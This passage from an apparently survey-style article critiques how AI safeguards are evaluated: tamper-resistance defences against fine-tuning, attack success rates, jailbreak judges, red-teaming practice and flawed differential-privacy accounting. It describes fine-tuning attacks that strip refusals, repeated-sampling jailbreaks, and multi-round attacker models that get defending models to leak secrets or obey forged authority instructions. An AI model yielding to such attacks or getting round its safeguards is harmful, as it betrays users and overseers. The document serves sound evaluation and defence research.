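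Tamirisa and colleagues report the result of each attack separately. They found that TAR's protection varied under parameter-efficient fine-tuning and under some learning rates not used in its training. They also disclose a bug in the first version of their tests, which supplied the fine-tuning data in orders already used to train TAR. After they fixed it, the safeguard still held for 500 steps in nearly all the attacks, but its performance between 500 and 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data.

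Tamirisa and colleagues also expanded the list with attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR. One of these mixed harmless and harmful texts. Including a short version of it in TAR's training reduced the average score after that kind of attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two of the 26 were of that kind, and they account for about 2 of the nearly 10 percentage points, so the extra training evidently helped against other attacks on the list as well.

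The evidence is weaker for TAR's other use, making a model keep refusing harmful requests. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning the models and then giving them a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Before any fine-tuning, they had succeeded more often against the TAR model (31.4%) than against the ordinary one (14.7%).

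In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested refusals much more broadly, on 21 open models. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR. They ran eight kinds of fine-tuning attack and one attack that alters the model's internal activity while it runs. Two of the fine-tuning attacks used harmless data, to imitate developers who weaken a safeguard by accident. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. From these, they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost at most a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

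The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of how specific and convincing the answers to harmful requests are. For every one of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. TAR lowered the highest score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model, more than the other defences did. But even before any attack, the model defended with TAR answered only 18% of the general questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, although part of the drop came from not following the required answer format. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with.

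Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three base models. None of the defences withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. These results don't overturn TAR's biology figure, because TamperBench measured whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they have lost dangerous knowledge. Well-known attacks other than fine-tuning also threaten such safeguards. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that these attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

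### "Worst-case" scores over a short list

Hossain and colleagues call a model's highest score across the nine attacks its "worst-case" harmfulness. Strictly, it is the worst case among the attacks they ran. How researchers combine the results also matters, as an invented example with three attacks and four test cases shows:

| Attack | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails |
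| B | fails | fails | succeeds | fails |
| C | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The average success rate of the three attacks is 25%. The best single attack succeeds in 50% of cases. An attacker who may try all three on each case succeeds in 75%, and an attack that nobody has run yet might succeed in the fourth case too. In general, let $r(a,x)$ be the harm that attack $a$ does in test case $x$, let $L$ be the list of attacks the researchers ran, and let $A$ be all the attacks the threat model allows. Averaging over the $n$ test cases gives

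$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{a \in L}\frac{1}{n}\sum_x r(a,x) \;\le\; \max_{a \in L}\frac{1}{n}\sum_x r(a,x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_{a \in L} r(a,x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sup_{a \in A} r(a,x).$$

TAR's headline figure is an average over attacks, which is the first expression. TamperBench's worst-case score is the second. AutoAttack corresponds to the third, because an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. "Worst-case" normally means the fourth, which is also how Uesato and colleagues define adversarial risk.

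Calling a score "worst-case" does little harm when the score is high. If nine attacks push every model above 0.74, adding more attacks could only make the result worse. But if a future defence had a "worst-case harmfulness of 0.1", that would mean only that nine known attacks had failed, and somebody deciding whether to release the model might think that no attack could succeed. The choice of attacks already matters within TamperBench. One attack was the most harmful on 14 of the 21 models, but running it alone would have understated the risk for some of the other seven.

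A search for the highest score can also exaggerate the danger. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose, one attack left Qwen3-8B answering harmful requests but cut its score on general questions from 59% to 18%. Such a model might give little practical help to anyone planning harm. The limit excludes such attacks, so their worst case covers only attacks that leave most of the model's ability intact.

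### What fixed tests are good for

Static tests are useful because they need little compute and different teams can repeat them exactly. A developer who updates a model every week can run the same thousand attack prompts each time, and if more succeed than before, the update has probably weakened a safeguard. A fall in successes is much weaker evidence that the model has become more robust, because it may only have learned to recognise those prompts. The developer could reasonably report that "known attacks succeeded 2% of the time", which doesn't imply that new attacks would fail.

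Adaptive tests are harder to compare because every team runs a different attack, and one team may be more skilled or spend more on computing than another. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that earlier adaptive attacks are generally difficult to compare against because they lack reproducible implementations. Language models also make it harder to agree on what counts as success. Changing an image within a fixed limit is a well-defined task, but *Position* (2025) argues that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. These difficulties are a good reason to publish a static result alongside the adaptive one, with the budget and code for both.

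Automation may remove some of these difficulties. *AutoDojo* offers a standard adaptive test that needs few queries. *Claudini* (2026) uses AI agents to invent new attack algorithms, which outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated now looks too strong, since software can do part of the redesigning that they did by hand. Developers could still design defences to beat a standard automated attack. Nasr and colleagues warn against doing this with their own attacks, because withstanding them is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

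The best argument for imperfect defences is that they make attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors, which screen text for signs of an attack, can stop unsophisticated attackers. Their study can't show how much effort a defence adds, because they assumed an attacker with plenty of compute and didn't try to measure the difficulty. TamperBench provides some direct evidence. Hossain and colleagues tried a weakened fine-tuning attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster, a defence they had tuned against this attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in the same experiment scored at least 0.82.

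Tamirisa and colleagues make a similarly limited claim when they discuss TAR's weaknesses, writing that tamper-resistance makes an attack harder at first but that attackers can eventually get round it. "Withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning on these texts" would express that claim better than "tamper-resistant" does. Even claims about how hard an attack is need outside checks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of defences for open models whose inventors often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

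## Attack success rates and red teaming

Success rates from different papers often can't be compared, and this problem goes well beyond the defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. An attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempted attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. The rate is an estimate that depends on both the system under test and four choices by the researchers: which harmful requests they use, how many attempts they allow, how the judge decides, and how they set up the system.

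### One try or fifty

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives a certain kind of request. Researchers who send each request once will report a rate of about 2%. Others might send each request 50 times and count a success if any of the 50 answers is harmful. If the tries are independent, they will report

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

With 100 requests, the second team collects 5,000 answers. About 100 of these are harmful, spread over about 64 of the requests. Both 2% of answers and 64% of requests are correct figures for the same system, and papers call both kinds of figure the "attack success rate". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, while the published figures usually give the fraction of goals the attacker achieved.

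A reader can't convert one kind of rate into the other without the results for each request. In this invented example, the average chance per try is always 2%:

| Chance of success per try | Rate with one try | Rate with 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 64% |
| 4% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 44% |
| 100% for one request in 50, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% |

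Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in two Llama 2 chat models. They tested 100 harmful requests under 49 settings for how the model chooses each next word, and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The one-try success rate stayed at about 20% under almost all the settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave a small chance to others that had practically none before, and those often succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

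They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the quantities that the rates stand for to be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it stands for.

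Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) made a comparison that fails the first condition. They reported that their attack succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. Their attack varies the model's settings without changing the request. It collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, ran for 500 steps, and the judge saw a single answer to the final string. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. GCG may still be the weaker attack, but this comparison doesn't establish that. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 tries, using strings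 from earlier in its search.

An elaborate attack can also look better than a plain request only because it gets more tries. Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each, but sent the plain requests they used as a baseline only once. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the baseline scored 31%, the best method scored 88%, and many of the others scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to that model 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the methods evidently did no better than repeating the plain requests.

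### Fifteen rounds against an attacker that learns

Many tries make an attack look strong, and a single try makes a defence look strong. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured both rates on the same contests. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model tries to make another break a rule, for instance by revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier ones, while the defender starts afresh each time. A program checks the output for a specific violation, so the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion of what is harmful. Each defender faced 315 contests:

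| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, when they stopped to save computation.

These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. An attack with an independent 1% chance per round would succeed within 15 rounds about 14% of the time, and a defender with no first-round losses in 315 contests could still have a true first-round loss rate near 1%. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier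 ones won none.

In another experiment, attackers won 57.4% of contests against defenders that started afresh and 31.5% against defenders that remembered the earlier rounds. A paper that says only "15 attempts" leaves out whether the defender had this memory, which can nearly halve the attack success rate.

### Requests and settings

The overall rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are too close to rank the two models, but the models fail at different things. Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with more contests. In one, Opus revealed a secret from its session in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In the other, the attacker forged an instruction from someone in authority, such as one to change a reviewer's score for a paper. Gemini gave in 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. Gemini would therefore rank above Opus on a benchmark with mostly secret-keeping tasks, and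 below it on one with mostly forged instructions.

Some of the requests used to measure attack success are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They reported success rates above 80% on requests about political activities, and took this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy. They found one that would clearly break the policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable. Several of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, so a model could be marked as failing for truthfully saying yes.

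The number of requests limits the precision of an attack success rate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that common datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers sometimes use as few as 40. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. If 20 of 40 succeed, it runs from roughly 34% to 66%. These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for differences between the test requests and what real attackers would ask.

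Beyer and colleagues also ran GCG against one Llama 3.1 model while changing details that papers often leave out. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the conversation template, the filter on the characters GCG could use, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. It fell to 47% without a system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these setups. In a separate test on an older model, mishandling a single invisible space cut the rate by 28%.

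Most such tests also make the model choose the most probable next word every time, so it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Deployed chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so these tests can miss a harmful answer that users would see once in every twenty conversations.

### How the judge decides

The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes the usual rule, which counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot". If a request gets several answers, the attack counts as successful when at least one of them contains no listed phrase. The rule is attractive for large experiments because it needs almost no computation and always gives the same result. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 such phrases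 as its main judge for about 215,000 answers and also reports a model's verdicts.

This rule measures whether the model refused in the expected words. It counts nonsense, a change of subject or an unusually worded refusal as a successful attack, and it misses cases where the model apologises and then complies. Graded judges are meant to measure how much harm an answer could do. One of the judges in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* scores answers from 0 to 1 and counts only scores above 0.5 as successes. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but gets the lowest mark on both of the judge's rating scales. The phrase list would count that useless answer as a successful attack.

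Any judge makes mistakes, and their effect on the rate is easy to calculate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one try per request, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose the true attack success rate is 50% for each system. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on system A, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on system B. It is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports success rates of 46% for A and 60% for B.

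Beyer and colleagues point out that repeated tries make false positives worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have an apparent attack success rate of about 39% after 50 tries.

Real judges make more mistakes than that. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several judges with human labels and found that GPT-4 agreed with people 88% of the time. The judge from the GCG paper agreed about 80% of the time and wrongly counted 23% of failed attacks as successes, while one based on BERT, an older language model, missed 74% of successful attacks. A judge's accuracy can also change with the answers it assesses. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested judges on models with and without defences, and the best one matched the human labels 82% of the time in one setting and 90% in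 the other.

Beyer and colleagues measured how much two widely used model judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, disagree. On almost 5.3 million answers, the success rates they produced differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models. The gap varied even among four versions of the same original model, so a fixed correction wouldn't make the two judges' results comparable.

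Changing the judge can reverse how models rank by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) for one attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) treats attacks that people labelled "partially successful" as successes when it needs a yes-or-no answer, but a stricter study could reasonably count them as failures. Style can also mislead a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites work in which judges gave more weight to politeness and formatting than to correctness or safety, and other work in which models fooled safety classifiers with answers that only sounded harmful.

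A defence can also exploit the judge. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, describes a hypothetical defence that runs the judge on every answer and blocks any that it labels unsafe. Its attack success rate would be zero by definition, however many harmful answers the judge missed.

Beyer and colleagues also defend using imperfect measurements. They argue that automatic judges are the only practical way to assess millions of answers, that small sets of requests let researchers with little computing power test ideas quickly, and that a large enough effect will be visible despite the noise. The last point is a good reason to trust a very large effect, such as the one adaptive attacks had on MetaSecAlign, since no plausible change of judge would explain it. It is not a reason to trust a ten-point difference between systems from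 two different papers.

### What security specialists mean by red teaming

Many attack success rates come from tests called red teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term to the US military, where by the 1960s "red teams" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. In computer security, a red team looks for weaknesses from an adversary's point of view. Feffer and colleagues also cite a warning that red teaming "is not an audit", because people may share less about vulnerabilities if they think they are being audited. Readers who know this history will expect testers to pursue an opponent's goals and change their approach when something fails.

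In AI, the term "red teaming" covers much more. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the company exercises lasted six or seven months. Some testers could only send prompts, but some experts could also use versions of the model without its safeguards. In one exercise, language models wrote the attacks. Some early work called red teaming was open-ended experimentation to learn what a model could do, with little attempt to break it. All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

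Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by method. People wrote the attacks by hand in 20 of them and had help from AI in 42. Another 14 used an automated search, and 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as the training data or the model's poor grasp of less common languages. The survey included papers on jailbreaking, so some of the 104 may never have used the term "red teaming". Two thirds of the papers covered only harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, which makes it especially hard to say what counts as a successful attack.

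### What practitioners do under the name

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Two who worked for outside contractors described something close to red teaming in the security sense, in which testers act as malicious hackers. Others compared the work to content moderation. An expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed nothing beyond it.

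Some interviews raise doubts about how adversarial the testing was. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after the software had been built, when serious findings would be expensive to fix. One recalled that by the fifth day of a test, the boss was hinting that the defending team should win.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse "red teaming datasets". Twenty saw red teaming as searching for prompts that make a model fail. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction. One of these two said their paper didn't deal with "technological red teaming", but the team had used the label because the users they studied were trying to jailbreak a chatbot. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single prompts, although several knew that a longer conversation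 can draw out answers a model would refuse to give in response to a single prompt. Most participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the proportions may differ inside companies.

The phrase "red teaming dataset" stretches the meaning of red teaming, since a red team changes its approach when an attack fails and a dataset is fixed. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues apply the phrase to well-known collections such as AdvBench, which contains 500 adversarial strings from 2023. Whether the name fits depends on how researchers use the collection. Some take each request as a goal and have a person or a program search for a wording that achieves it, which is close to what a red team does. Others send the requests exactly as written and count the refusals. This is a static attack, and the model's developer may have seen every request in advance.

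A fixed list also contains less variety than its length suggests. Participants complained that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially, and that most entries in another collection, BeaverTails, reword the same few harmful actions. A model that has learned to refuse one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse twenty rewordings too, and each refusal counts toward its pass rate.

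*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. This definition is loose enough to include running a fixed list of prompts, because it doesn't require an adversary.

### Discoveries and pass rates

The best reason to keep the term broad is that loosely structured testing finds problems. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. The English answer was a sarcastic warning about going blind, while the Chinese one was not to worry and to keep using the phone. Finding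 this difference depended on someone thinking to ask in both languages, and it is useful to know about even if nobody can say how often it happens.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism. They call it an "existence proof", which supplies examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common it is. It needs no representative sample of requests or fixed number of attempts, and people can inspect each example. A definition of red teaming limited to trained adversaries with a formal threat model might exclude many of the people who find such examples.

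A term as broad as "red teaming" becomes a problem when somebody attaches a pass rate to it. "The model resisted 98% of red-teaming attempts" suggests that people thinking like attackers failed 98% of the time. The same sentence could describe a test that sent 500 published requests once each and checked the responses against a list of phrases. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tried each request 50 times would succeed at least once on about 64% of the requests. A model that avoids several thousand banned terms may still express the same ideas in other words.

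An attack success rate from human testers is also hard to interpret. Feffer and colleagues found that people with limited time kept returning to topics where harmful answers were easy to get. This raises the success rate but leaves the more difficult risks untested. If the organisers told testers to cover harder topics, the rate would probably fall, even though the model was the same.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is valuable as a "big-tent idea", but that offering it as an answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater". They also suspect that outsiders think the work is more systematic than it is. Reporting a percentage encourages that belief. A developer could avoid this by publishing a list of the failures testers found, and describing the result on fixed requests as "98% of 500 fixed requests refused on the first try".

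## Privacy guarantees calculated for a different training procedure

Differential privacy sets an upper limit on what any attacker could learn about a single training record, whereas an attack success rate gives only a lower bound on risk. Developers get the upper limit from a proof, without running any attacks. But the proof covers only the training procedure it describes, and many developers have trained their models with a different one.

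### What epsilon limits

Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves chance, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except for one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

Adding or removing one record can make any result at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance, $\delta$, of perhaps one in 100,000. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

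The formula also limits membership inference. An attacker who wrongly flags a fraction FPR of non-members can correctly flag at most $e^\varepsilon \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$ of members. With one false alarm per thousand non-members, an attacker can find at most about 0.27% of members if epsilon is 1, and about 2% if it is 3. If epsilon is 7, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict this attacker.

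The limit has to hold in the worst case. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who has help from the model's trainer and everyone else in the dataset. The proof also assumes the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model.

### How private training works

Ordinary training takes a batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how to change the model's weights to reduce the loss on that record. It then moves the weights according to the average. The usual private version, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), has four steps:

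1. **Form a batch** of about $b$ records from the $n$ in the dataset.
2. **Clip the gradients.** Shorten any gradient $g$ that is longer than a fixed length $C$, by multiplying it by $\min(1, C/\lVert g \rVert)$. No record can then pull the weights harder than $C$ allows.
3. **Add noise.** Sum the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each coordinate, and update the weights.
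4. **Add up the privacy loss.** After the last batch, a program called a privacy accountant calculates epsilon from the noise level $\sigma$, the number of batches and the way the batches were formed.

*Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) describes the resulting guarantee as "not measured but *computed*". The privacy accountant computes it from the developer's description of the training run, without checking the run itself. The first step in that description is the one developers most often get wrong.

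### Two ways to form a batch

Most privacy accountants assume Poisson subsampling, in which every record has an independent chance $b/n$ of entering each batch. Most training code instead shuffles the records, splits them into batches of equal size and uses the batches in order. Shuffling is more convenient because fetching random records from a very large dataset is slow, and because machine-learning software and hardware work best with fixed-size batches.

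Suppose a dataset has 50,000 records and each batch has 500, so one pass takes 100 steps. Under Poisson subsampling, a record has a 1% chance of entering each batch. Over the whole pass, it has about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of entering no batches, a 37% chance of entering exactly one, and a 26% chance of entering two or more. Under shuffling, every record enters exactly one batch.

Poisson subsampling allows a smaller epsilon because it is uncertain whether a record is in any given batch. Suppose the noise in one step ensures that including a record in the batch makes any result at most 2.72 times as likely, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1 (ignoring $\delta$). The record is in the batch only 1% of the time, and otherwise the step runs as if the record did not exist. Overall, the record can make a result at most $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2.72 \approx 1.017$ times as likely, so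 the epsilon for the step is only about 0.017. The privacy accountant then combines the 100 steps. The total is usually less than the sum of the epsilons for each step, because evidence of the record's presence in one step may be offset by evidence of its absence in another.

Shuffling may not protect a record nearly as well as Poisson subsampling, even though the attacker doesn't know which batch the record is in under either method. Chua and colleagues used a simple example to show why. The target record contributes +1 to its batch's total, and every other record contributes −1. With shuffled batches of 500, the target takes another record's place, so its batch totals −498 before noise, while all the others total −500. If a blank that contributes nothing replaces the target, that batch totals −499. The target's batch stands out because the batch size is fixed. Under Poisson subsampling,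 the target is added to a batch without displacing another record, so the other records' contributions don't reveal which batch it is in.

Chua and colleagues calculated epsilon for one pass of 10,000 steps, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$:

| How the batches are formed | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| Poisson subsampling | below 1.96 |
| Shuffling | above 10.99 |
| Fixed order, no shuffling | about 11.00 |

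Shuffling can't be less private than a fixed order, so its true epsilon lies between the last two figures. Shuffling adds almost no protection here. A developer who shuffled the data and used the Poisson calculation would report an epsilon of 1.96.

In the same example, an attacker could do better than the guarantee allows by guessing that the target is present whenever any noisy batch total is above −497. By Chua and colleagues' formulas, the attacker would make this guess in about 2.3% of runs with the target and 0.004% of runs without it. An epsilon of 1.96 would limit the rate in runs with the target to 0.03%, so the actual rate is more than 70 times the limit.

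The Poisson calculation doesn't always overstate the privacy of training on shuffled data. Chua and colleagues proved that for large enough values of epsilon, Poisson subsampling gives a weaker guarantee than even a fixed order. But developers who want strong privacy usually care about small values, where the Poisson calculation can greatly understate the risk of shuffling.

### Leakage measured with published settings

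The mismatch dates from the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD, in which Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled the data "for efficiency" but assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis". Many later papers did the same. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) used membership inference as an auditing tool to find out how much this mattered.

Their audit runs the procedure many times, sometimes with a target record and sometimes with a blank in its place. An attacker sees the noisy results and guesses which was used, by comparing how likely the results would be in each case. If $\alpha$ is the attacker's false-positive rate and $\beta$ the false-negative rate, the measured epsilon is

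$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\alpha-\delta}{\beta},\; \ln\frac{1-\beta-\delta}{\alpha},\; 0\right\}.$$

This is the smallest epsilon that would permit the attacker's success, so, like any attack result, it is a lower bound. To allow for luck, Annamalai and colleagues used the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals for both error rates. For one pass of 100 steps with $\sigma = 1$, the Poisson calculation gives an epsilon of 0.73, but the audit of shuffling found at least 4.01. Using the records in a fixed order would give about 4.4.

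They then tested 101 combinations of settings from two 2022 papers, one on private image classifiers and one on private language models. The image paper stated that it trained with shuffling and reported the Poisson guarantee. The language-model paper did not mention shuffling, and Annamalai and colleagues found it only by reading the code. In about two thirds of the settings, the measured epsilon was substantially higher than the reported one. The largest gaps for four of the datasets were:

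| Dataset | Steps per pass | $\sigma$ | Reported epsilon | Measured epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 781 | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 117 | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 440 | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 11 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

For MNLI, the measured epsilon is 12.73, about four times the reported value of 3. Because epsilon is an exponent, this increases how much more likely one record can make a result from about 20 times to about 340,000 times.

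These measurements come from a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the attacker controls every record's gradient. Annamalai and colleagues also attacked small networks they had trained themselves, but not the published models. They trained these networks, including one that sorts pictures of clothes, with a reported epsilon of 1 and batches of 100. An attacker who could insert one gradient into each batch, in addition to the target's, reached an epsilon of about 3.5. With batches of 1,000, the same attacker reached only 0.96, within the guarantee. An attacker who could insert only the target's gradient found no violation, even with the smaller batches.

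The definition of differential privacy covers the strongest attacker, whereas many unlearning papers don't specify one. A developer could argue that a realistic attacker would learn much less than the worst-case figures suggest. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish a differential privacy guarantee. A developer who wants credit for resisting weaker attackers can publish an audit that describes the attacker, without calling the result a guarantee.

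### A correct theorem about another procedure

The other misleading scores come from a weak attack or an imprecise measurement, and a stronger test can correct them. Here the theorem about Poisson subsampling is correct, and the privacy accounting may contain no arithmetical error, but the developer used a different training procedure. The number is therefore exact only for a model trained with Poisson subsampling, and it doesn't limit the actual model's leakage, even approximately.

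The fault is hard to notice because a reviewer who repeats the calculation will get the same epsilon, and the training run shows no sign of the error. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) notes that a flawed privacy mechanism often seems to work "*too well*", with smooth training and improved accuracy. To find the error, someone has to compare the accountant's assumptions with the code that loads the data.

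Further audits can't correct the reported epsilon, because they only raise the lower bound. Developers who have already trained with shuffling can use the epsilon for a fixed order as a valid upper bound. It is usually much larger than the epsilon for Poisson sampling, so they would have to report a weaker privacy guarantee or retrain with more noise.

### Disclosure, small gaps and practical alternatives

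Some developers and libraries do state that their calculations assume Poisson subsampling. Chua and colleagues note that TensorFlow Privacy, a library from Google, includes a reminder of this for users. Opacus, a library for PyTorch, can form batches by Poisson subsampling. The substitution is also less harmful in research that only compares accuracy, since McKenna and colleagues say that it hardly affects how well models perform. They add, however, that it "invalidates the privacy guarantee", and a disclosure in the methods section doesn't give the true epsilon.

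The gap can also be negligible. Annamalai and colleagues found no substantial gap in a third of the published settings, and the largest gap for CIFAR-10 was only 2%. That setting used 11 very large batches per pass and a lot of noise, so Poisson subsampling would probably have added less uncertainty. But nobody could have known the gap was small without measuring it, and the audit gave only a lower bound.

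The best answer to the problem is to run the procedure that the theorem describes. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, showed that this is practical for a dataset of about 46 million online advertisements. They spread the random draws over many computers and set a maximum batch size $B$. If a draw is too large, the program discards the surplus records. If it is too small, the program fills the batch with dummy records that have no effect on training. This departs slightly from Poisson subsampling, so they add a correction to $\delta$ of at most

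$$T\,(1+e^\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{batch size} > B],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. In the example with 50,000 records and an average batch of 500, the chance of drawing more than 650 is below one in a billion. With a maximum of 650 and an epsilon of 1, the correction over 100 steps is less than 0.0000004.

At the same noise level, models trained with Poisson subsampling predicted clicks about as well as models trained with shuffling. When the researchers gave shuffling the extra noise that its lower bound on epsilon requires, it did worse than Poisson subsampling at strong privacy levels and slightly better at weak ones. In ordinary training without noise, Poisson subsampling did worse than shuffling, perhaps because some records never entered a batch.

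### Libraries and audits in 2025 and 2026

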